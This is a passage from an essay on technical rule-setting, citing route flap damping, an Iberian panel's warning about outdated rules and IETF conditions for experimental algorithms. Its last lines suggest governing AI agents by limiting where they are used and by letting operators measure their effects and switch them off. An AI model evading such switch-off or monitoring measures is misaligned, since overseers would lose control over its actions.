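The strongest objection to shared rules is that they can preserve a bad design, as happened with the default settings for route flap damping. According to the trade publication Enlit, the Iberian panel also warned that technical rules can become outdated or ineffective, and recommended regular monitoring by the authorities. Learned controllers change faster than power plants, so a numerical limit for them could become outdated sooner.

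The IETF reduced this risk by using criteria without thresholds, but violations of such criteria are harder to prove. Its conditions for experimental algorithms may transfer better to AI agents, since those conditions limit where people use an algorithm rather than how it works. An operator can measure an agent's effect on a shared system and switch the agent off without knowing how it works.
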